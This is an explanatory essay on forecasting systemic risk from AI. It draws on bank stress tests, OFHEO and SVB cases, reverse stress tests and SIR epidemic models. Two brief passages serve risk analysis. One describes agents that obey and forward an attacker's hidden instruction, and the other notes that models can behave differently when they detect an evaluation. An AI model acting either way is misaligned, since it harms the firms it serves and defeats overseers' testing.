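# Using stress tests, epidemic models, climate scenarios and simulation to anticipate systemic risk from AI

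## What AI systemic risk is, and the tools for studying events that have not happened

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads from one part of a system to others, or hits many parts at once, until the whole system stops working. The term comes from banking, where one lender's failure can leave other lenders short of cash and, eventually, sound firms without credit. AI systemic risk is systemic risk created or worsened by the wide use of AI systems or by the financing of AI. A model that thousands of hospitals rely on would be one source. The debt that pays for data centres would be another, if losses on it could stop banks from lending.

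People who want to prepare for such failures have borrowed methods from older fields where people also have to plan for events they cannot observe in advance. Bank supervisors run stress tests, epidemiologists model outbreaks, and climate researchers write scenarios of future emissions and warming.

### Two meanings of the term

The usual definition of systemic risk in finance comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, wrote it for the G20 governments after the 2008 crisis. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously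 harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance.

Suppose share prices fall by a third and people spend less because they feel poorer. The damage may be severe, but it is not systemic under this definition as long as banks keep lending and payments keep clearing. It becomes systemic once the fall weakens banks so much that they cut credit. The guidance lists three criteria for judging how much the financial system depends on any one institution: size, interconnectedness and substitutability (whether others could take over its services). Small institutions can also matter as a group if they all fall into distress at the same time.

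The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a rather different sense. It applies the term to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that contain it. Examples in the European Commission's *Recital 110* text include major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. The European Union's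 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed other entries in Article 3 but not this definition.

Financial authorities start by asking whether a service could stop, while the European legislators started from what a model can do. Each approach can therefore cover risks that the other leaves out. If every lender in a country used the same modest language model to read loan applications, lending could halt on the day it failed. That is a systemic risk in the 2009 sense, but hardly in the Act's, because the danger comes from dependence on the model and not from frontier capability. A frontier model that helped one person make a pathogen could fall under the Act even if no bank or hospital had ever relied on it, and the EU's Code of Practice for model providers lists biological weapons among its systemic risks.

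Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that the Act's definition goes against decades of research that places systemic risk in the interactions between components. They also note that, oddly, a model can lose its "systemic" status when newer models overtake it, even if people use it as before. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to put duties only on the largest models, such as a clear rule or lighter burdens for small companies, but object that the Act confuses the choice of whom to regulate with the question of where the danger lies. That seems right, and it makes the older, functional meaning the better guide to failures that involve many institutions.

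### Contagion and common exposure

A whole system can fail by contagion, when trouble spreads from one institution, person or AI agent to another. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a sequence of actions with little supervision. For example, a supplier's agent might read a document in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, then copy that instruction into its messages to customers, whose own agents obey it and pass it on. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, warn that agents can influence each other this way through ordinary language, so cutting the technical links between them may not be enough to stop the spread.

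The other route is common exposure, when many actors suffer at once because they depend on the same thing. If ten banks each run a separate AI model, and each model has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on any day, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If the ten banks instead share one model with the same 1 in 100 chance, each bank still has a failure about once in a hundred days on average, but every failure now hits all ten. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues compare this to a biological system without diversity, which a single change in climate can destroy.

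Economists have long separated these routes. De Bandt and Hartmann (2000), in *Systemic Risk*, used a "narrow" sense of the term that covers domino effects and a "broad" sense that also includes widespread simultaneous shocks. They also found the two hard to distinguish in data. When a dozen banks fail in the same month, the first failure may have caused the others, or a recession may have caused them all, and many of the statistical tests they surveyed did not control for the recession. The right remedy depends on the cause. An emergency loan to the first bank can stop a chain of failures but does little against a recession. Similarly, disconnecting the first compromised agent may end a contagion, but when many users share a faulty model, disconnecting one of them leaves the rest with the fault.

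Real crises tend to mix the routes. In *Systemic Risk*, a lecture he gave as president of the European Central Bank, Trichet (2009) added the slow build-up and abrupt unwinding of imbalances, and noted that all these mechanisms can reinforce each other. Nagaraj and Lee describe a mixture peculiar to agents, which will start to move together if they defer to one another more heavily under stress, even though they share no model. These risks also exist outside finance. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, give the example of a decentralised power grid under AI control, where one mistake could cause a widespread blackout. They also include slow damage, such as the polarisation they attribute to the interplay of social media, ranking algorithms and public opinion.

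### Why past losses are a poor guide

An insurer can price car accidents from last year's claims because accidents are common and next year's drivers will behave much like this year's. Neither condition holds for system-wide AI failures.

First, the record is short. Suppose that an AI service has run for three years without such a failure. If failures arrive at a constant average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of three years without one is e<sup>−3*λ*</sup>, which stays above 5 per cent until *λ* reaches about one. Three years without a failure therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent standard, a true rate of nearly one a year. Assuming a constant rate is also generous, because developers replace their leading models within months and the errors of one model are weak evidence about its successor.

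Nagaraj and Lee add that old default rates stay informative while conditions stay the same, because the economy does not adapt to defeat a bank's credit model. Attackers trying to defeat an AI agent's safeguards change their methods when a safeguard works, so past attacks set no upper limit on future ones.

Even banking, which has centuries of records, has few systemic crises to study. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) cites a database in which the typical OECD country suffers a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. According to the paper, the same weaknesses lie behind almost every crisis since 1763: heavy borrowing, a rush for the safest assets once survival is at stake, and mistrust between institutions that cannot see each other's position. But the details differ every time, partly because the authorities take precautions against the failures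 they foresee. History therefore helps somewhat in predicting how a failure would spread, but much less in predicting what would trigger it. Using AI does not solve this problem, since AI models also learn from data, and Cecchetti and colleagues expect the models' predictions of extreme events to be poor or missing altogether.

### One bad day, described six ways

Forecasts, scenarios, projections, simulations and the two kinds of stress test are easy to confuse, so it helps to apply them all to one invented case. A country has twenty banks, and ten of them use the same AI model, M, to screen incoming payments for fraud. One day M goes wrong and holds back genuine payments.

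A *forecast* states what will happen, or how likely it is, in a way that someone can score afterwards. "There is a 5 per cent chance that M will fail for a full working day before the end of 2027" is a forecast. A single forecast like this is hard to judge, since unlikely things sometimes happen. It is easier to judge many together, because if a forecaster gives 5 per cent to each of a hundred unrelated events, about five should occur.

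A *scenario* is a coherent description of how events could unfold, with no claim that they will. For example, a faulty update reaches M at nine on a Friday morning. For eight hours the ten banks receive far less than they are owed, while their own payments go out as usual, and at five o'clock engineers restore the old version. This scenario can't be scored for accuracy because it makes no forecast. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel on climate science, describes its scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

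A *projection* is a model's estimate of what would happen if a scenario's assumptions held. If Bank A, one of the ten, opens with 6 billion euros in cash and loses 500 million an hour while the fault lasts, its projected cash after eight hours is 2 billion. This projection can be correct even if M never fails.

A *stress test* compares the result with the minimum needed to survive. If Bank A needs at least 1 billion to keep paying its debts, it passes with a billion to spare.

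So far the other nineteen banks have not reacted. A *simulation* computes how a system behaves step by step. The kind that matters most here is the agent-based model, in which many separate actors follow rules and react to each other. For example, each bank might delay its own payments when expected money does not arrive. Suppose these delays raise Bank A's losses to 900 million an hour for the last four hours. Bank A then loses 2 billion in the morning and 3.6 billion in the afternoon, closes with 400 million, and fails the test it passed when the other banks did not react.

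A *reverse stress test* starts from failure and works back to the events that would cause it. Bank A is in trouble once it has lost 5 billion. At 500 million an hour, a ten-hour fault would be enough, which is only two hours longer than the fault in the scenario. An eight-hour fault would also be enough on a day when the bank lost 625 million an hour, perhaps because wages were due. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, recommends reverse stress tests for finding scenarios that threaten an institution. Nagaraj and Lee think they matter most for AI agents, because analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios beforehand. However, working backwards finds only causes that the analyst's model can represent.

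### From trigger to loss

With any of these tools, an analyst has to specify five links: a trigger, an exposure, a means of transmission, a response and a loss. The table lists them for the faulty model M and for the hidden instruction that passes between agents.

| Link | Faulty model M | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what goes wrong first | A bad update | An attacker plants text in a document |
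| Exposure: who depends on it | Ten banks out of twenty | Companies whose agents read the supplier's messages |
| Transmission: how trouble passes on | Unpaid banks delay their own payments | Each agent forwards the instruction |
| Response: what people and machines do | Engineers restore the old version; the central bank lends cash | Staff disconnect agents and process orders by hand |
| Loss: what it costs | Late wages, firms without credit | Stolen money, missed deliveries |

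The AI Act defines "risk" in general as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That may be enough for one faulty product, but with many connected firms, most of the difficulty lies in what happens between the trigger and the loss. In their guidance, the IMF, BIS and FSB emphasize the response, since the same failure does less harm to everyone else in a country with robust payment systems and good arrangements for handling failed banks. A fast-moving crisis can undo this advantage. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to compress crises that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours, which would leave people little time to respond.

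### Deep uncertainty and reflexivity

More data would fill some gaps in the chain, but others persist because of *deep uncertainty*, where experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. The idea builds on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. In the case of M, one expert may expect unpaid banks to delay their payments. Another may expect them to give each other credit for the day, because they know that the fault is technical. Bank A fails if the banks delay and survives if they give credit, and running more simulations cannot settle which they would do. The question may have no settled answer. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that when each bank's best move depends on what it expects the others to do, the same starting point can lead to quite different outcomes.

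A supervisor most needs to know that the verdict on Bank A depends on a single untested assumption about behaviour. One can always take a weighted average of the two experts' views, since anyone who had to bet would name some odds, but the average hides this dependence. It is often more useful to look for a precaution that protects the bank whichever expert is right, such as a second screening model on standby.

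*Reflexivity* occurs when publishing or acting on a model changes the behaviour that the model describes. Forecasts don't change a hurricane's path, but depositors who read that Bank A has failed a stress test may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Or the bank's managers may heed the warning and buy the standby model, so that M's bad day passes without harm and the warning looks mistaken. Danielsson and Uthemann trace the problem to two ideas in economics. According to the Lucas critique, people change their decision rules when policy changes. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The IMF, BIS and FSB kept their criteria for systemic importance general partly because firms could game more specific ones. An AI system may also react to the test itself. Nagaraj and Lee note that a model that can detect an evaluation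 may behave differently there than in ordinary use.

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the five links: the past record of stress tests, epidemic models and climate scenarios; mathematical theory about firms that rely on the same AI; controlled experiments with AI investors and AI agents; simulated societies built out of language models; observations of deployed systems through incidents and surveys; expert judgement; and official exercises, in which authorities rehearse a failure with the institutions that would have to deal with it.

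## Bank stress tests: how they work and how well they have warned

Stress testing came to finance from engineering. Banks first used it to check individual portfolios of loans or investments, and around 2000 the IMF and central banks began applying it to whole national banking systems. After the 2008 crisis, supervisors in the United States and Europe made stress tests a regular requirement for large banks. Anderson writes in *Stress Testing and Macroprudential Regulation* that, for most of the largest banks, passing the test became the rule that determines how much capital they must hold.

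### From scenario to pass mark

A bank's capital is the funding it gets from shareholders rather than from depositors or other lenders. If a bank has lent out 100 and owes its depositors 90, its capital is 10, and borrowers can default on 10 before any depositor loses money. Supervisors measure capital against risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe loan of the same size.

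A test begins with a scenario that, by convention, should be "severe yet plausible". *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) explains this as severe enough to be meaningful and plausible enough for people to take seriously. In the 2026 test by the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026), unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and share prices by 58 per cent. The design is countercyclical, meaning the assumed downturn is steeper when the economy is strong, so that banks don't run down their capital in good years.

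The Federal Reserve then estimates losses by running its own models on data that the banks must report. Its *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projected losses of 17.1 per cent on credit card balances but only 1.5 per cent on ordinary home mortgages. Total projected losses for the 32 banks tested were $708 billion.

Banks also keep earning money in a recession. Over the nine quarters of the scenario, the 32 banks earn $719 billion before they set anything aside for bad loans, slightly more than they lose. Their combined capital still falls from 12.8 per cent of risk-weighted assets to 11.2 per cent in the fourth quarter, mainly because the losses come sooner than the income, and then recovers to 12.7 per cent. The weakest bank, First Citizens, falls to 6.7 per cent, which is above the pass mark of 4.5 per cent.

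In the last step, regulators act on the results. The law professor Kathryn Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that a bank that falls short usually has to build up capital by paying its shareholders less. In the United States, even a bank that passes must hold a buffer on top of the minimum, and the further its capital ratio falls in the test, the larger the buffer. In 2026 the Federal Reserve suspended this step and kept the buffers unchanged until 2027 while it took comments on its models.

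A hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 billion euros and capital of 12 billion, or 12 per cent of those assets. In the scenario it loses 9 billion and earns 3 billion, which leaves capital of 12 − 9 + 3 = 6 billion. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its capital ratio falls to 6 per cent, and the bank passes.

### Why banks that pass alone can fail together

This calculation takes market prices from the scenario and assumes that the banks' own actions don't change them. But suppose several other banks, short of cash after their first losses, sell the same kind of bond, and its price drops by a tenth. The bank in the example owns 20 billion euros of these bonds, so its holding loses 2 billion euros in value even though it has sold none.

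| Billions of euros | Bank tested alone | With forced sales by others |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 12 | 12 |
| Losses in the scenario | −9 | −9 |
| Income | +3 | +3 |
| Second-round loss on bonds | none | −2 |
| Capital left | 6 | 4 |
| Minimum | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

A supervisor could test every bank in the country separately, pass them all, and still miss the further losses caused by banks reacting to the initial shock. Borio and colleagues consider this the main technical weakness of stress tests, because such feedback is central to financial crises. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, falling prices and vanishing credit made each other worse. Banks that cut lending to protect themselves can also weaken the economy, which leads to further losses on loans. Modellers agree that tests should include these effects, but the effects depend on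 how people behave under pressure, which is very hard to model.

System-wide tests try to calculate how institutions would react to the first losses and how those reactions would affect everyone else, then repeat the process. *Systemic Risk in Finance*, a set of lectures by Hałaj, a stress-test specialist at the European Central Bank (ECB), describes an agent-based model of Canadian banks built on monthly supervisory data. In the first round, banks that face withdrawals use their assets to raise cash. In the second, conditions worsen for other banks, which are connected to the first group through funding, assets that both hold and market sentiment. The model can then show how large a withdrawal has to be before it damages the system.

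Such models can also help distinguish contagion from common exposure. Borio and colleagues describe an Austrian model from 2006 that traced how one bank's default would affect the banks that had lent to it. The effect was small, and banks that failed together in the simulation did so mostly because the same economic shocks had hit them all. However, this result covers loans between banks, and little can be inferred from it about forced sales.

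In the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario of 2023 and 2024, about fifty banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors told the Bank how they would act in a market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect and went back to them for a second round. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. Testing each firm separately could not have revealed this mismatch. However, firms may not do in a crisis what they said they would.

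Stress tests still have gaps. Hałaj notes that most tests cover either losses or withdrawals, although each can cause the other, and that supervisors with limited mandates tend to test one sector at a time. Many tests also hold the bank's balance sheet fixed for up to three years, which makes banks easier to compare, but any real bank would change its balance sheet in that time.

### Passing until the end

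The first US attempt to tie capital requirements to a stress test involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to check every quarter whether each could survive ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test, and prominent economists concluded that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

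Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business, to find out what went wrong. The companies' regulator, OFHEO, had estimated its default model using loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, even though lenders had changed how they granted loans. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what the model predicted. The scenario was also too mild. House prices in it rose for the first ten quarters and fell by 11 per cent from their peak, compared with 18 per cent in reality. Finally, the test covered only mortgages already on the books, but the companies failed mainly because of loans made in 2007 and 2008.

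OFHEO could have avoided some of this. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter and added facts such as borrowers' credit scores, the shortage of capital appeared a year earlier. When they also used the actual fall in house prices as the scenario, it appeared at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover. The first result is the more serious criticism of OFHEO, because the second depends on knowing how far prices would fall, which nobody knew in 2006. OFHEO probably neglected these updates because the law required it to publish the whole model, so any substantial change meant a burdensome round of rule-making.

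Other tests of the time did no better. On 19 August 2008 the IMF reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, and in October the country's three largest banks collapsed. Borio and colleagues know of no system-wide test before the crisis that identified the growing weaknesses. They argue that tests run in calm times will tend to reassure people falsely.

Their argument starts from the timing of crises. In 43 banking crises across 30 countries, output had usually not fallen much when the crisis began, credit was still growing, and house prices had not dropped substantially. A typical stress test instead assumes that a deep recession comes first and then damages the banks. Before a crisis, profits are high and defaults are low, so banks look unusually strong when they enter the test. The models also reflect average past relationships, in which moderate shocks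 do moderate harm. To produce serious damage, the supervisor must therefore assume a shock so large that few people will find it plausible.

Before the crisis, banks paid about 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more to borrow from each other than a nearly riskless rate. During the crisis this gap rose above 3 points. If a supervisor had proposed a 3-point gap as a scenario in 2006, people would not have believed it, because they judge what is plausible largely by what they have seen. Requiring scenarios to be "severe yet plausible" therefore works worst when a warning would be most useful. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) also found, in a large sample of past crises, that most scenarios drawn from history were milder than what followed, unless the economy was already weak.

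### Tests in a crisis, and after one

These difficulties shrink when the economy is already weak. In early 2009 US supervisors tested the 19 largest banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets. Everyone could see where the losses were coming from, and nobody had to be persuaded that a severe recession was possible. In May the supervisors announced that ten of the banks needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. Investors widely found the results credible, and uncertainty about the banks fell.

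Before the test, Congress had given the Treasury $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to recapitalise any bank that could not raise funds from investors. Judge considers this backing critical to the test's rigour, because regulators hesitate to publicly expose weak banks unless they can contain the consequences. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, made a similar point in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025). He also mentioned guarantees on bank funding and other emergency support, so it is hard to say how much the test contributed to the recovery in confidence.

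Europe's tests show that the method can fail even during a crisis. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. That November Ireland needed a rescue package of 85 billion euros, largely because of its banks. In July 2011 the supervisors tested 90 banks, and the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a projected capital ratio of 10.4 per cent, against a pass mark of 5 per cent. Less than three months later it had lost access to short-term funding, and governments broke it up. The 2010 test had largely ignored possible losses on government bonds that banks planned to keep, although investors were worried about government debt. The 2011 test measured Dexia's capital, but the bank's most urgent problem was a shortage of cash. Europe also had no common fund to put capital into banks that failed the tests.

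Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had never taken the federal stress test when it failed in March 2023, and Quartz reported at the time that it was not on the Federal Reserve's latest list of banks to be tested. A 2019 rule had reduced testing for banks of its class from every year to every two years. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it revealed losses, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion the next, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fed calls for shakeup of banking rules after SVB failure*.

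The test would probably have missed the problem anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that interest rates fell in the 2022 scenario. Falling rates raise the value of such bonds, but the bank failed because its bonds had lost value. Nearly every earlier scenario had also combined a recession with falling rates. CU Times' *Fed's bank tests overlooked risk of rapid rise in interest rates* (2023) lists two exceptions, in 2013 and 2015, and all 31 banks passed the 2015 test. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors, who had been slow to see the weaknesses and to have them fixed.

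One remedy is to use more scenarios, as Feldberg (2024), a Federal Reserve analyst during the 2009 test, recommended to Congress. Barr had announced additional exploratory scenarios in October 2023, though ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that they would not affect banks' capital requirements.

Defenders of stress tests reply more broadly that a test can be useful without foreseeing anything. It makes banks hold capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause. It also makes them disclose what they own, so investors need not assume the worst about every bank. The largest US banks had common equity of about 5.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009. By the first quarter of 2026 the figure was 12.4 per cent, on a slightly different measure, according to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026). Tougher international capital rules arrived in the same years, so the tests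 don't explain the whole increase. The defenders' argument is a good one for losses, but it doesn't cover a run on deposits, and it holds only if the scenario is harsh enough to require a large buffer, which OFHEO's was not.

### How much of the test to reveal

Banks have long complained that they cannot plan for a test whose models are secret. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to make the test more open. The Federal Reserve will now invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years so that requirements vary less. Barr, who voted against the changes, said they would significantly weaken the test and take away its credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra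 alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*.

Publishing the regulator's models has two drawbacks. The first is the inertia that Frame and colleagues found at OFHEO. It has already reappeared in a small way at the Federal Reserve, which left its models largely unchanged for the 2026 test because they were out for public comment. The second is that banks may copy the models. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a commentary on the US tests, recalls that Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture". Banks that know the regulator's model have reason to copy it and neglect their own, and then they all have the same blind spots. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) therefore recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own models, and warns that too much disclosure encourages banks to game the test. However, if regulators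 keep their models secret, outsiders cannot find the errors in them.

### The ECB's reverse stress test of 2026

Supervisors can avoid much of the argument over which scenarios are plausible by setting the size of the loss and asking banks what could cause it. In 2026 the ECB told 110 banks to devise a geopolitical scenario that would cut their main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. The bank in the earlier example would have to find events that cut its ratio from 12 per cent to 9 per cent or less. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) reports a median one-year fall of 2.25 to 2.5 percentage points in national banking systems that lost capital in past crises. The target was therefore somewhat worse than a typical crisis. It would still leave most banks far from failure, so the exercise was milder than a strict reverse stress test.

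The banks came up with varied scenarios, including war, sanctions, interrupted energy supplies and cyberattacks. They could not assume any new government support. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including a closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, faulted the exercise for missing the crisis in the strait, since some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. The ECB answered that it had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, not the most likely one. That is fair, but people who choose their own scenario may well choose one that is already in the news.

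Some banks needed far more extreme events than others to lose 300 basis points. These banks may be safer, or their models may be barely sensitive to shocks, and the ECB is concerned about the second possibility. Several banks also projected hardly any strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital, although the two have tended to occur together in past crises.

The most useful finding was how the banks would try to limit the damage. Fifty-nine per cent said they would suspend or cut dividends, 50 per cent would reduce or stop new business, and 40 per cent would sell portfolios of assets. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but if two fifths of the banks sell at once, they will get poor prices, as in the table above, and if half of them reduce or stop new lending, sound companies may go without credit. No bank could have seen this from its own answers, but the ECB could because it had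 collected answers from all 110 banks.

Eighty-six banks listed cyberattacks among the operational disruptions in their scenarios, and 44 listed an interruption of services from outside providers. But these risks were not part of the 300-point target, so the exercise did not show how much capital banks might lose from such disruptions. The exercise was mainly a way to learn, like the climate tests that central banks also run. Its results did not change the ECB's guidance on how much extra capital each bank should hold, though weaknesses in a bank's methods could still affect its requirements.

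### What the method needs, and what AI lacks

Judge wrote her account of bank stress tests for Microsoft, as part of an effort to learn from other fields how to test AI. She emphasizes that a test's benefits and difficulties depend on the conditions in which regulators run it. Regulators could be frank in the 2009 test because the means to repair the banks already existed. This suggests that before testing whether society could cope with the failure of a widely used AI model, somebody has to decide what will happen if the answer is no.

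Bank tests also rely on a measurable buffer, capital, which is a single number with a legal minimum. Nothing equivalent exists for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, but the ECB's liquidity tests offer a possible model. They measure a bank's survival period, which Hałaj describes as ending on the first day that the bank's available cash no longer covers what it has to pay out. A hospital could estimate how many hours it could treat patients safely with its AI switched off, and check the estimate by switching it off for an afternoon.

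Data on losses are a harder problem. OFHEO went wrong even with decades of mortgage records, and new products have no such history. Borio and colleagues give the example of securities backed by pools of loans, which were fairly new before 2008. Analysts commonly assumed that these would behave like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues ran a severe test based on that assumption, using the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds and price falls three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. The real losses were still worse in every rating class except the safest. An analyst who estimates the effects of an AI failure from the record of ordinary software failures runs the same kind of risk.

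A regulator must also be able to require firms to provide information. The Federal Reserve and the ECB can demand figures in a common format from every large bank they supervise. To test the failure of a shared AI model, a bank supervisor would also need information from the model's developer and its cloud provider, which may be in another country or under another regulator. The banks could report that they use the model, but they might not know which of their other suppliers use it.

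The largest gap in a stress test for AI may be the lack of an agreed remedy. A bank that fails its stress test needs more capital, and the dispute is about how much. If ten banks could not process payments without the same AI model, the remedy might be a second model, more staff who can do the work by hand, or a limit on how many banks may depend on one supplier. These options would cost different people money, and a second model would help little if it shared the first one's faults. Until the authorities choose among them, they have reason to hesitate before publishing a bad result, just as bank regulators would have had in 2009 without the $700 billion rescue fund.

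## Epidemic models: how they work and how their COVID-19 projections fared

Contagion is the whole calculation in an epidemic model, whereas in most bank stress tests it is an extra round of losses that the supervisor can choose to add. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the classic theory of epidemics in 1927, and many of the models that governments consulted in 2020 are based on it.

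### Three equations and a threshold

The simplest version divides a population into people who are susceptible (they can catch the disease), infected (they have it and can pass it on) and recovered (they are immune, or dead). Let *s*, *i* and *r* be the shares of the population in each group, and suppose that everyone mixes at random. An infected person would infect *β* others a day if everybody were susceptible. Since only a share *s* are, the infected as a group cause *βsi* new infections a day. Meanwhile a fraction *γ* of them recover each day. That gives three equations for how the shares change over time:

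d*s*/d*t* = −*βsi*

d*i*/d*t* = *βsi* − *γi*

d*r*/d*t* = *γi*

If *γ* is 0.1, people stay infectious for ten days on average. If *β* is 0.25, the first case infects an average of 0.25 people a day over that time, or 2.5 in all. This is the reproduction number, R, at the start of an outbreak. Epidemiologists write it R<sub>0</sub>, and it equals *β*/*γ*.

The second equation also gives the threshold for growth. Infections rise only while *βs* is larger than *γ*, or equivalently while R<sub>0</sub> × *s* is larger than 1. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so an outbreak can grow only if R<sub>0</sub> exceeds 1. Growth stops once *s* falls to 1/R<sub>0</sub>. If R<sub>0</sub> is 2.5, that happens when 40 per cent of people are still susceptible, so giving 60 per cent of people a fully protective vaccine beforehand would prevent the epidemic.

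Without a vaccine, far more than 60 per cent of the population catches the disease. Dividing the first equation by the third gives d*s*/d*r* = −R<sub>0</sub>*s*, and if almost everyone starts out susceptible, the solution is *s* = e<sup>−R<sub>0</sub>*r*</sup>. When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected, so *s* equals 1 − *r*, and the final share *r* satisfies 1 − *r* = e<sup>−R<sub>0</sub>*r*</sup>. For R<sub>0</sub> = 2.5, *r* is about 0.89. The epidemic overshoots 60 per cent because 23 per cent of the population is infected when growth stops. These people infect fewer than one other person each on average, but another 29 per cent of the population still catches the disease before the epidemic ends.

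### Most introductions die out

An average of 2.5 can hide large differences between people. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), the Imperial College London study published a week before Britain's first lockdown, assumed that infectiousness varies from person to person according to a gamma distribution with shape parameter 0.25. Under that assumption, the most infectious fifth of people account for about four fifths of the spread.

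Uneven infectiousness changes what happens when one infected traveller arrives in a new city. If everyone were equally infectious and R<sub>0</sub> were 2.5, 8 per cent of infected people would infect nobody, by chance alone, and about 11 per cent of introductions would die out. With the uneven distribution, 55 per cent of infected people infect nobody and 71 per cent of introductions die out. The average number of people each person infects is the same in both cases, so the introductions that survive must lead to more infections on average, often because somebody early in the chain infected a dozen others. Three introductions that died out are therefore weak evidence that a city is safe. If ten infected travellers arrive separately, the chance that all ten chains die out is only about 3 per cent.

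Chance makes the size of an outbreak hard to predict even when R is below 1 and every outbreak is bound to end. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* finds that, even if a forecaster knows the rates of infection and recovery perfectly, the standard deviation of the final outbreak size is larger than the average size unless R is below about 0.41.

The pattern of contacts can also change the threshold for an outbreak. Suppose everyone has six contacts and the disease has a one in ten chance of passing along each. Each newly infected person caught it from one contact and can pass it to the other five, infecting 0.5 people on average, so the outbreak dies out. Now suppose the average is still six, but nine people in ten have only two contacts and the tenth has 42. Seventy per cent of all contacts now lead to someone with 42 contacts, who can infect 41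 others. A person reached through a random contact has 29 further contacts on average, so R rises from 0.5 to 2.9 and the outbreak can grow.

Protecting the hubs, who make up a tenth of this population, would stop the spread, whereas protecting people at random would require covering about two thirds of the population. Real contacts also cluster in households and schools, which slows a disease because infected people meet many others who already have it.

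### The same early curve, very different epidemics

Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow at a rate of *β* − *γ* a day. Researchers can estimate this rate from case counts, but the later course of the epidemic depends on the ratio *β*/*γ*. The two epidemics in the table both double every 4.6 days at first, so nobody could distinguish them using early case counts.

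| | Infectious for ten days | Infectious for five days |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate *β*, per day | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Recovery rate *γ*, per day | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Early growth, per day | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| R<sub>0</sub> | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Immune share needed to stop growth | 60% | 43% |
| Share infected at the peak | 23% | 11% |
| Share infected in the end | 89% | 71% |

A health minister would need to plan for twice as many hospital beds in the first case as in the second. Better information on how long people stay infectious would show which case applies, but collecting it takes time for a new disease.

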